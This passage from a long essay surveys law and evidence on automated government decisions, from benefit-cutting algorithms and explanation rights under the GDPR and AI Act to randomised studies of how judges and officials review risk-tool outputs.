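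Automation mostly affects the second factor. Different caseworkers' mistakes usually have different causes, whereas one fault in a program could cause all 150 wrong cuts. Checking 100 random cases against the full files before cutting anyone's benefits would cost $15,000 at the same price per case and reveal about 15 errors, enough to show that something was wrong. Such testing is often much better value than hearings, but it won't help a claimant whose problem is unique to her, such as a stranger's wages recorded under her name.

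*Mathews* also sets a higher standard than its outcome suggests. Before cutting benefits, the agency gave people in Eldridge's position a summary of the evidence, access to everything it had relied on and time to respond. An authority that lets software cut benefits and only then sends a letter with a reason code provides much less than the procedure the court approved. The Social Security Administration accepts that people have a property interest in continuing to receive its benefits, which due process protects.

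### Two automated cuts in court

American courts have applied these principles to several automated systems, including the Idaho budget tool in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Michigan compared its list of people on food assistance with a police database of felony warrants and automatically cut off those who matched. Federal law excludes people who are fleeing to avoid prosecution, but a warrant doesn't show that the person named in it is fleeing or even knows about it. Walter Barry, a man with a developmental disability, lost his assistance because someone else had used his identity. In *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the policy violated food assistance law and that its notices gave people too little information to satisfy due process.

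A better notice could have helped Barry show that the warrant was not his. It would have been less useful to someone who was correctly matched to a warrant but wasn't fleeing, because the match was enough under the state's rule. That person needed a court that could strike down the rule.

In Arkansas, the problem was a lack of public notice. Nurses had decided how many hours of home care disabled people needed until the state gave the task to an algorithm that grouped people by their answers to a questionnaire. One woman with cerebral palsy went from 56 hours of care a week to 32. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the system in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, because the department had probably failed to announce the change properly and invite comments on it. The litigation also revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly.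 A claimant would struggle to discover such an error from her own result, but a doctor or disability organisation might have found it if the state had published the method and asked for comments.

### What an appeal can correct

An appeal can catch almost any error in an individual decision if the person hearing it can examine the facts again. But the claimant has to start it, and claimants who don't are easy to overlook. In *Mathews*, the two sides cited very different error rates for the agency. Claimants won 58.6% of appeals against decisions the agency had already reconsidered, but the overall reversal rate was only 3.3%. The 58.6% rate probably overstates how often the agency was wrong because it covers only people confident enough in their case to continue, while the 3.3% rate counts a decision as correct whenever the claimant gave up.

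In 2024 a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that the state had unlawfully ended people's coverage under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, while relying on a new automated eligibility system. He wrote that people should not need "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering" to get the coverage they are entitled to. An appeal corrects only the case before the tribunal unless someone applies the result to similar cases, which Australia's government failed to do with Robodebt. A class action can correct many similar cases together, but it needs lawyers and usually takes years.

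In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum with stricter requirements for federal agencies' "high-impact" AI systems, those whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. By April 2026 agencies had to test these systems, assess their impact, monitor them and, where appropriate, offer timely human review and a chance to appeal. They had to stop using any system that did not comply, unless it had a waiver.

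The memorandum dropped its 2024 predecessor's separate requirement to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision, even though people who don't know AI was involved are unlikely to ask for a review. It also creates no rights that an individual can enforce in court. It doesn't govern how states run their own systems, and states administer food assistance, Medicaid and unemployment insurance.

### What counts as an explanation

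Article 15 of the EU's GDPR requires organisations that make solely automated decisions about people to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" on request. The Court of Justice of the EU explained what this means on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that she could not afford it.

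The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

Suppose a benefit authority gives claimants three points for moving house twice in a year, two for an irregular income and two for a recent change in their household, and automatically suspends payments at five points. It explains to a claimant with five points that her payments would have continued with four or fewer, and that she would have had only two points if she had moved once instead of twice. She realises that the system has counted a corrected postcode as a move. The explanation has revealed an error in her record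 that the formula alone would not have shown.

But a regular income would also have kept her below five points. If the authority had mentioned only that, she might never have found the mistake. An explanation based on a change in the data can be accurate and still leave out the change that matters most to the claimant. To be useful here, it has to list the entries that contributed to her score. Even with a complete list, she could not tell whether people who move twice a year commit more fraud, because that requires outcomes for many claimants.

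The Court of Justice also ruled on trade secrets, which companies had invoked in the United States to keep defendants from seeing the methods behind COMPAS and TrueAllele results. A company that wants to keep information secret must give it to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. National law must not settle every such conflict in the company's favour in advance.

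The right has two gaps for benefit claimants. It applies to the solely automated decisions that Article 22 covers, so an authority may avoid it by giving an official a meaningful part in the decision. The GDPR also lets governments restrict access rights by law to protect important public interests, including social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills the first gap. It applies when an authority bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if an official makes the final decision. If the decision significantly affects a person and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't explicitly entitle her to know why the system gave her a high score. She might learn that an official relied on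 the score and an inconsistent address, but not what raised the score. It is also doubtful whether anyone can use the right before December 2027, when the postponed rules on high-risk systems for benefits start to apply.

Both rights require the person to ask. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a new law. The committee's chair says people should know when AI plays a part in decisions that affect them. Asylum claimants currently don't know when the Home Office uses AI to summarise their interviews.

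### SyRI and the secrecy of risk models

In some cases the authority won't explain the system to anyone. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. Public bodies, which could include the tax authority, the police and municipalities, supplied data about people to a foundation. The foundation replaced the names with codes, combined the data and compared them with a risk model. It then restored the identities in the suspicious cases and sent those files to the social affairs ministry, which looked for connections between them before anyone received a risk notification.

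The government did not disclose the risk model, the algorithm that applied it or the ministry's method of finding connections. It gave only a few examples of indicators. One was that someone who had several garages and had owned several vehicles was probably hiding assets.

Civil rights groups and a trade union sued, and in February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state had a legitimate reason to fight fraud and that it made sense to use new technology. But the legislation allowed SyRI to combine 17 categories of data, and the court found that it did not strike a fair balance between the benefits and the intrusion into private life.

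The lack of transparency was central to this conclusion. The state had not given even the judges enough information to check how the model worked. The authorities did not automatically tell people that SyRI had flagged them, so they could hardly dispute a risk notification. The court was also concerned that the state had used SyRI in poor neighbourhoods, where it could reinforce prejudice without anyone being able to check.

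The government argued that fraudsters would use details of the model to avoid detection, and it withheld them from Parliament for the same reason. This is a reasonable argument against publishing every threshold but a weak one against showing the model to a court in confidence. Publishing the indicators would also do little to help fraudsters who could avoid them only by giving up the fraud, a point Jorgensen makes about criminal law.

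The SyRI judgment applies to systems that nobody outside the government can check. The case depended on organisations with the money and expertise to sue, since most people whose data SyRI processed did not know it. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the immediate effects are limited, because the court ruled on this legislation and not on automated fraud detection in general. A government could probably meet many of the court's objections by publishing its indicators and notifying the people it flags, even if its model was poor.

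### Assessment before use

An impact assessment is supposed to find problems before a system harms anyone. Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the system, which groups the system may affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The body must then report the results to a regulator.

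An Article 27 assessment could catch an error like the one in Robodebt, because an official who had to list the people affected by averaging would probably think of those who worked for only part of the year. But Australian officials already knew about the problem, and the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. The assessment depends on authorities reporting the weaknesses of systems they want to use. Article 27 doesn't require the regulator's approval or specify how much risk is too much.

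Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, goes further by attaching specific duties to the result. It covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials to make them. Before using one, a department fills in a questionnaire about matters such as the system's purpose, its data and how easily people could recover from a wrong decision. The answers produce a score from 0% to 100%, which places the system at one of four levels:

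| Level | Score | Likely effect of the decisions | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, easily reversed | May be automated |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible | May be automated |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse | A person must make it |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | A person must make it |

Duties such as outside review and explanations also become stricter at higher levels. A department can therefore automate minor decisions cheaply and concentrate its staff on serious ones. It must also publish the assessment, so outsiders can criticise its answers.

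However, a weakness of the score is that it also depends on what the department says in the questionnaire about its efforts to reduce the risks. If these measures earn at least 80% of the available points, the directive's scoring method deducts 15% from the risk score. A system that scored 54% would then drop from level III to level II, and a person would no longer have to make the final decision. Since the department answers the questions itself, it has a reason to describe its precautions generously. Good precautions reduce risk, but consulting stakeholders doesn't make it easier for a family to recover from losing its home.

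The Canadian government can discipline a department that ignores a government directive, but because a directive is not a statute, a person harmed by the breach may have to find another legal ground to challenge the decision.

### Australia's unfinished reform

Australia is deciding whether to put similar duties into law. In July 2023, the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to monitor them, and the government accepted both recommendations. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) records a consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and received more than 40 submissions. In April 2026, the government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) said the framework was still in development.

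The government wants the framework to be "technology-neutral". This is sensible, because a law limited to AI might not cover a formula that divides a year's wages by 26, and the EU's AI Act probably doesn't. In July the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* listed the framework again, this time as a priority for AI safety. Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, noted how long ago the commission had recommended it.

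Agencies have continued to automate decisions. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) reports on a tool that determines how much support older Australians receive to live at home. According to the independent MP Kate Chaney, staff could not override results they thought were wrong, and some people lost support as their condition worsened. Patricia Sparrow of the Council on the Ageing wants people to have access to someone with the authority to change the result.

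On 7 September 2026 Chaney introduced a bill to implement the commission's two recommendations. A machine-written summary on the legislation-tracking site OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), lists its main duties. Agencies would have to assess risks before automating a decision, notify the people affected and give them a meaningful explanation. Staff would have to be able to override high-risk systems, and the bill would generally prevent agencies from automating decisions that call for discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could audit systems, and a public register would list them.

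An audit power would be a significant addition because it would let the Ombudsman examine many decisions without waiting for complaints. It would not guarantee good audits, as the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation of Robodebt showed. The entry on OPAX, dated 7 September, lists the bill as before Parliament, with no recorded votes.

A narrower duty takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including most federal agencies, will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions their computer programs make and what kinds of personal information the programs use. Pollock (2026), in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, explains that the duty covers decisions that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests. These statements may be more useful to journalists and advocacy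 groups than to a claimant, who can't learn from a privacy policy whether a program decided her case or what it got wrong. The government is still considering a proposal to let individuals request that information.

### Predictions of crime from a profile

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright. Since 2 February 2025, paragraph 1(d) has prohibited AI systems that use solely profiling, or personality traits and characteristics, to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime. The Act's preamble connects the ban to the presumption of innocence and lists examples of characteristics that are not enough for suspicion, including nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

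The ban does not apply to a system that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, if investigators have invoices from a company for work that nobody did, they may use AI to search its director's emails for related payments. But they may not use AI to pick suspects from a list of all company directors if its predictions are based only on a profile of each director's age, debts and address.

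This resembles the requirement of individualised evidence, but it applies much earlier than a verdict. Most of the philosophers who object to convicting someone on a group frequency would let the police use the same frequency to decide whom to investigate. The EU has decided that even this use can be unacceptable when predicting whether an individual will commit a crime. The stricter rule makes sense if a criminal investigation is itself a serious burden. Its drawback is that investigators who can't use a profile still have to choose whom to investigate, and their hunches may be no better founded.

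The ban covers suspicion based only on what kind of person someone is. Regulators can enforce it on their own initiative, even if the person doesn't know that a system has profiled them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and member states decide how far they apply to public authorities.

As with Article 22, the ban's effect depends mainly on the word "solely". An authority could add a few facts about a person's conduct to a profile and argue that it no longer relies solely on the profile. A court would then have to decide whether those facts have a real connection to a crime or were added only to avoid the ban. Without that scrutiny, adding a late tax return might be enough to legalise a system that otherwise relied on nationality and debt.

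The ban also covers only predictions of crime. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission gives the example of a tax authority that would break the ban by predicting criminal tax offences from characteristics such as dual nationality and number of children. But a model that predicts errors in benefit claims probably falls outside the ban even if it uses the same characteristics, because an incorrect claim need not be a crime. The Dutch tax authority said its childcare benefit model predicted such errors. Predictions about places are generally allowed too, so the police may send more patrols to a neighbourhood that a model rates as high-risk.

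### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Some scholars think that the law should worry less about whether a person decides and more about whether the decisions are good. In 2020 the American legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examined four possible justifications for such a right:

- Human decisions might be more accurate across the population.
- People have an interest in taking part in decisions about them and in giving and receiving reasons.
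- Machine decisions might not be individual or reasoned enough.
- Automation might have harmful effects on other people or on society.

Huq concludes that none of them supports a general right to a human decision. He argues that the sensible limits on machine decisions come from what the technology can do. The technology needs a large number of similar decisions and enough past data to make useful predictions. This excludes many matters that courts settle at trial, but not decisions on welfare, bail and sentencing. Where the technology is suitable, he proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, as the best way to deal with most concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination.

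He also questions how different human and automated decisions are, since people choose a system's data, design and purpose. He sees a demand for a human decision as a demand about when a person should be involved.

One of his examples shows that insisting on human judgement can make decisions less accurate. The city of Flint, Michigan, had used a machine learning tool to find dangerous water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, it went back to human decisions and found defective pipes at a far lower rate. The example has limited relevance to benefit decisions, because digging up the wrong pipe doesn't involve falsely accusing a person.

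The proposal's main advantage is that it addresses errors that hearings and appeals tend to miss. Suppose an authority says that each claimant in a group has a 60% risk of having been overpaid. A court orders a careful check of 100 of them, chosen at random, and learns that only 30 were overpaid. If the 60% figure were correct, the expected number would be 60, with a standard deviation of about five (√(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 4.9), so chance would almost never produce a result as low as 30. No single claimant could show this from her own case. A similar check would have exposed Robodebt much sooner than its recipients did by appealing one at a time.

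Yet calibration in the statistical sense is a weak guarantee, because a model can be calibrated overall while overestimating risk for one group and underestimating it for another. To deal with discrimination, Huq's right would have to require more, such as testing the scores separately for people of different nationalities. It would also need reliable records of who committed fraud, which authorities often lack.

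Other scholars defend rights that accuracy alone can't satisfy. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that people should be able to challenge decisions about themselves, in addition to any regulation of the system as a whole. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson give a more direct reason for human judgement in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be liable to be judged in the same way, and a machine never is. This argument is most persuasive for criminal verdicts. It seems weaker for routine benefit payments, where claimants would wait longer for approval by someone who might one day need the same benefit.

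The case for letting people contest a decision is stronger, because even an excellent system makes mistakes that only the person affected can easily spot. Huq himself describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A court could have found the system well calibrated without learning anything about her. She needed someone to look at her record, which an official eventually did.

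## How well human reviewers perform

Reviewers can add errors as well as correct them. The official who looked at Catherine Taylor's record removed a false match, but officials can also reject a correct match because they misread a date or believe a lie. Review makes decisions more accurate only if reviewers correct more errors than they add.

### Errors corrected and errors added

Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. Officials review every case and correct 40 of the errors, but they also change 45 of the 900 right results to wrong ones. This leaves 60 old errors and 45 new ones, so 105 results are wrong instead of 100.

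Let e be the share of the system's results that are wrong, c the share of wrong results that reviewers correct, and s the share of right results that they spoil. The error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

The error rate after review is lower than e only if c/s is greater than (1 − e)/e. In the example, c is 40% and s is 5%, so the officials are eight times as likely to change a wrong result as a right one. With an error rate of 10%, they would have to be more than nine times as likely for review to reduce errors.

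If the system were wrong in 300 of the 1,000 cases, the same officials would correct 120 of those errors and change 35 correct results to incorrect ones, leaving 215 errors. The same review can therefore reduce errors when a system is inaccurate but add them when it is already accurate.

For yes-or-no decisions, review reduces the number of errors if reviewers are right in more than half of their overrides, the cases in which they depart from the system's result. In the example, 40 of the officials' 85 overrides were right, or 47%.

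Some errors are also worse than others. If all 40 corrections restored payments to honest claimants and all 45 new errors let someone keep an overpayment, the review would be worthwhile as long as wrongly stopping a payment is at least 1.125 times as bad as missing an overpayment, which most people would probably accept.

An authority can rarely run this test on its ordinary work because it doesn't know which results were wrong. Researchers have mostly used cases with known outcomes, or tried to estimate the outcomes they couldn't see.

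### Comparing judges with a model

In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions about the prediction tools that criminal courts use: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges who work without it, and whether judges make better decisions when they see its output. A tool may predict better than judges and still not improve their decisions, for example because they ignore it when it is right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

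The AUCs of the tools in use show only moderate accuracy. It is harder to establish whether the tools predict better than judges, and the best-known evidence comes from a model that no court was using. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained it on arrests in New York City, where the law restricted judges to considering a narrow set of risks when setting bail. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional people from every risk level, not just the riskiest.

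In a simulation, following the model could have cut the crime rate (mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The judges tended to give too much weight to the current charge, so they released high-risk people accused of minor offenses and jailed low-risk people accused of serious ones.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict what the judges would do, rather than what the defendants would do. Even this model did better than the judges themselves, presumably because it captured their general policy but not the factors that varied from one hearing to the next, such as a defendant's manner or a judge's tiredness.

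Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Letting an algorithm decide the cases where they made these mistakes improved the results, but it was unclear whether letting it decide every case would.

### Predictions in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can address all three questions using the same cases. For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people online and asked them each to estimate how likely each of 25 defendants was to commit a crime or miss court if released before trial. The defendants were real and courts had released all of them, so the researchers knew what each had done. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw the score from a tool that the researchers had built to resemble those used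 in American courts.

Participants who saw the tool's score predicted better than those who didn't, but worse than the tool. Participants without the score rated 17.7% of the defendants who caused no trouble as more likely than not to cause it, compared with 14.8% for participants with the score and 10.1% for the tool. Only about a quarter of the participants who saw the score beat the tool over their 25 cases.

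The more confident the participants were, the worse they performed, and their opinion of the tool's accuracy was not measurably related to its actual accuracy on their cases. Of the 156 who described their strategy, the ten who said they simply followed the score did best. In a second experiment that year, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) also found that people did not adjust their reliance on a tool to its accuracy.

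Race affected how participants used the scores. When the tool gave a higher risk than people had estimated without it, the score influenced predictions about Black defendants 25.9% more strongly than those about white defendants. Participants also predicted a higher risk than the tool did for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants. Much of this effect seems to have been indirect, because participants raised the risk for people with many previous convictions, which the score had already taken into account, and the Black defendants had more convictions on average.

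*Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) compared people's predictions before and after they saw a computer's. Each of 103 participants read 50 short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. They then saw the computer's prediction, learned that the computer was right 68% of the time, and could change their answer. They did so in only 390 of 5,150 cases (7.6%), and 340 of those changes were towards the computer's prediction.

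| Experiment | Measure | People alone | People with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen | Harmless defendants rated as likely to offend or miss court | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |
| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues | Correct predictions | 60.2% | 61.6% | 68% |

Telling participants the true outcome after every case, which is far more feedback than any judge gets, made no discernible difference to how they used the advice. Paying them for correct answers did not make them more responsive to the advice either. They became more responsive only when they were paid to follow it, which leaves no reason to have a reviewer. These follow-up experiments had only 20 participants per version, so they could have missed a small effect.

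*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, combined 106 experiments and found the same pattern in many other tasks. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, showed gains. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so they mostly predate capable language models.

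These experiments are a poor guide to what a careful official would achieve. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) found that people recruited online for the same kind of task judged most cases in less than ten seconds. Participants also had hardly any information that the tool lacked. In Green and Chen's first experiment, they saw the five facts that the tool used plus the defendant's race and gender. A benefit official can learn more by reading a letter, phoning an employer or asking the claimant a question. The experiments show fairly convincingly that people don't improve a prediction by rethinking the same facts, but they don't test what happens when a reviewer has new facts.

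Seeing a score can also change what people try to achieve. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants decided on government loans as well as pretrial release. Seeing a risk score made them more cautious about lending, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. Their risk estimates could therefore have improved while the programme provided less of the aid it was meant to give.

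### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The strongest evidence from a real court comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest there, a court commissioner decides whether the person must deposit money to be released (cash bail) or only sign a promise to return to court (a signature bond). The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age, current charge and criminal record to score the risk of a new crime or a missed court date. A second set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation, which the commissioner can reject.

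From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers randomly selected half of the hearings to include the PSA. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The commissioners responded to the scores. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, commissioners gave signature bonds to 45% when they saw the PSA and 58% when they didn't. Most of the difference came from commissioners setting bail of $500 or less instead.

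But outcomes didn't change significantly. In cases with the PSA, 28% of people were accused of a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% in the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that the PSA seems to have been poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, not that the commissioners ignored good advice. The other is that bail seems to have made little difference to how people behaved. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would have behaved badly with a signature bond but well with low cash bail. If so, even setting bail with perfect predictions could have prevented few crimes.

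*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the commissioners' errors with the PSA's in the first 1,891 cases of the trial. A false positive is a case where someone had to pay cash bail but would have behaved well with a signature bond. Researchers can't identify these cases directly, because they can't observe how people who got cash bail would have behaved without it.

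Random assignment solves part of the problem. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 people, and an unknown number H in each would behave well with a signature bond. H should be about the same in both halves because people were assigned at random. If the commissioners give signature bonds to 560 of the people who would behave well without the PSA and to 570 with it, there are H − 560 false positives without the PSA and H − 570 with it. The PSA therefore prevented about ten false positives, whatever H is.

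With this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in errors when the commissioners saw the PSA. Seeing the PSA also did not make the commissioners better at choosing when to depart from its recommendations.

The PSA alone would have done worse than the commissioners. Following every recommendation would have produced substantially more false positives, and the researchers found no significant fall in missed risks to offset them. They tried weighting a false positive from one hundredth to 100 times as heavily as a missed risk, and the data did not clearly favour the PSA alone at any weight. Keeping human decision-makers in this court seems to have prevented unnecessary bail, while giving them the tool added little or nothing.

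The trial also shows why agreement with a system is a poor measure of reliance on it. The commissioners' decisions matched the PSA's recommendations in 75.5% of cases when they saw them and in 69.9% when they didn't. When they saw the recommendations, they rejected 48% of those for cash bail and 11% of those for a signature bond, so their overrides were mostly lenient.

An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found hints that the PSA led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy for either group.

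They also asked Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, to decide the cases using the same inputs as the PSA. It made more errors than the commissioners, and its decisions were harsher. Current models are far more capable, but any model given only age, charges and convictions lacks whatever else a commissioner learns at the hearing.

### When judges override

Other American studies compare decisions before and after a tool was introduced, or compare judges with each other. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment before every pretrial release decision. As Green and Chen recount in *Disparate Interactions*, the tool recommended immediate release without money bail for 90% of defendants. The share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level.

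More recent evidence from a large Texas county shows a similarly brief effect. When the county introduced risk assessment overnight, releases without money bail rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither change lasted more than two months.

In 2003, Virginia judges received a tool that recommended alternatives to prison for offenders with low risk scores. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found that the scores led judges to give high-risk offenders longer sentences and low-risk offenders shorter ones. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seem to have relied less on the scores over time.

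One reason is that the judges often departed from the tool to be lenient to young offenders. Young people reoffend more, so by the tool's standard these decisions were mistakes. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence, because a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who does the same thing. A judge who knows the risk and still chooses the shorter sentence hasn't made a prediction error. The net-error test is fair to reviewers only when their job is to predict the same outcome as the system.

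In the Virginia data, Black offenders also received longer sentences than the tool's recommendations and their other characteristics would explain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say this suggests that prejudice influenced some overrides.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined how 62 judges overrode an algorithm's recommendations in bail cases. They used the random assignment of cases to estimate whether each judge's overrides did better or worse than the algorithm would have. About 90% of the judges did worse and 10% did better. Most of those who did worse overrode the algorithm no more accurately than if they had picked cases at random.

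To find out why, the researchers collected details from case reports that the algorithm didn't use, such as whether a defendant was homeless. The successful judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people who lived in another state, although an out-of-state address did little to predict misconduct. Both groups used information the algorithm lacked, but the successful judges seem to have chosen facts that were more useful for predicting misconduct.

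Ten per cent of 62 judges is only about six, so we can't be sure that the same habits would distinguish good reviewers elsewhere. But the result explains how a trial could find no average effect even though individual reviewers differ greatly. Some people can improve on a system, but others may not, so an authority can't assume that its own reviewers do.

### Staff who caught faulty scores

A software fault in Pennsylvania provided a rare test of reviewers who had plenty of their own information. In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, staff on a child-protection hotline decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child would end up in care was high enough, the system marked the call as a "mandatory" investigation, which staff could skip only with a supervisor's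 approval.

Some of the scores were wrong because the software misread certain entries as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

Staff clearly used the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but their choices matched its scores more closely afterwards. They investigated 71% of the calls that should have counted as mandatory, up from 58% before.

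But staff also used their own judgment. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigations supported these choices. Social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

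Staff did less well when scores were too high. They investigated 66% of the calls that the system displayed as mandatory, and 57% of those it had marked that way by mistake. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no similarly clear sign that staff noticed when a score was too high.

We can't use these figures directly in the net-error test, because the recalculated score only estimated risk. A family flagged by mistake might still have needed a visit. After the tool was introduced, the share of investigations that ended without any services fell from 63% to 56%. This suggests that staff chose better with the tool than without it, although other things may have changed too. The drop doesn't show how well the tool would have done without staff.

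Staff may have made their decisions without realising that a score was wrong. They had heard the call and could look up the family's history in a database that still held the correct entries. Someone who heard a frightening account could decide to investigate whatever the score. The detective who checked Angela Lipps's face match used no such separate evidence.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these staff had also learned to make decisions before scores were introduced. People who start the job after a tool is in use may never develop the same skill. The data end in 2017, so the study can't show whether staff remained as independent afterwards.

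### Deferring to the machine

The child-protection study looked for two kinds of automation bias. An omission error occurs when a reviewer misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, an official might overlook an obvious forgery in a claim with a low fraud score. A commission error occurs when a reviewer acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. An official might stop a flagged payment even though payslips in the claimant's file contradict the flag.

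Some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. In a 2012 review, Kate Goddard and colleagues estimated that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 45%.

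The court studies more often show the opposite problem. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia frequently departed from their tools' recommendations, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no evidence that judges rely on such tools too much. Psychologists call the tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes "algorithm aversion". It can be as harmful as automation bias if the algorithm is better than the person.

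De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task explains some of this difference. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks where the answer already exists, such as reading a scan or diagnosing a fault in a cockpit. They have mostly found algorithm aversion in predictions of what people will do, where people expect errors and have their own opinions. If this is right, the court studies may be a poor guide to benefit fraud, because whether a claim is wrong today already has an answer. Benefit officials may defer to a flag more than judges do to a score.

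However, the best-known test with public officials did not find automation bias. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands using a scenario about renewing teachers' contracts. Participants received a prediction about the teachers and other information that cast doubt on it. In the first experiment, 605 people were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

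The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants followed a negative prediction more readily when it agreed with a stereotype about the teacher's group, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. The effect was about as strong for a human expert's prediction as for an algorithm's, so the algorithm didn't cause the prejudice, but participants could use its prediction to justify acting on that prejudice.

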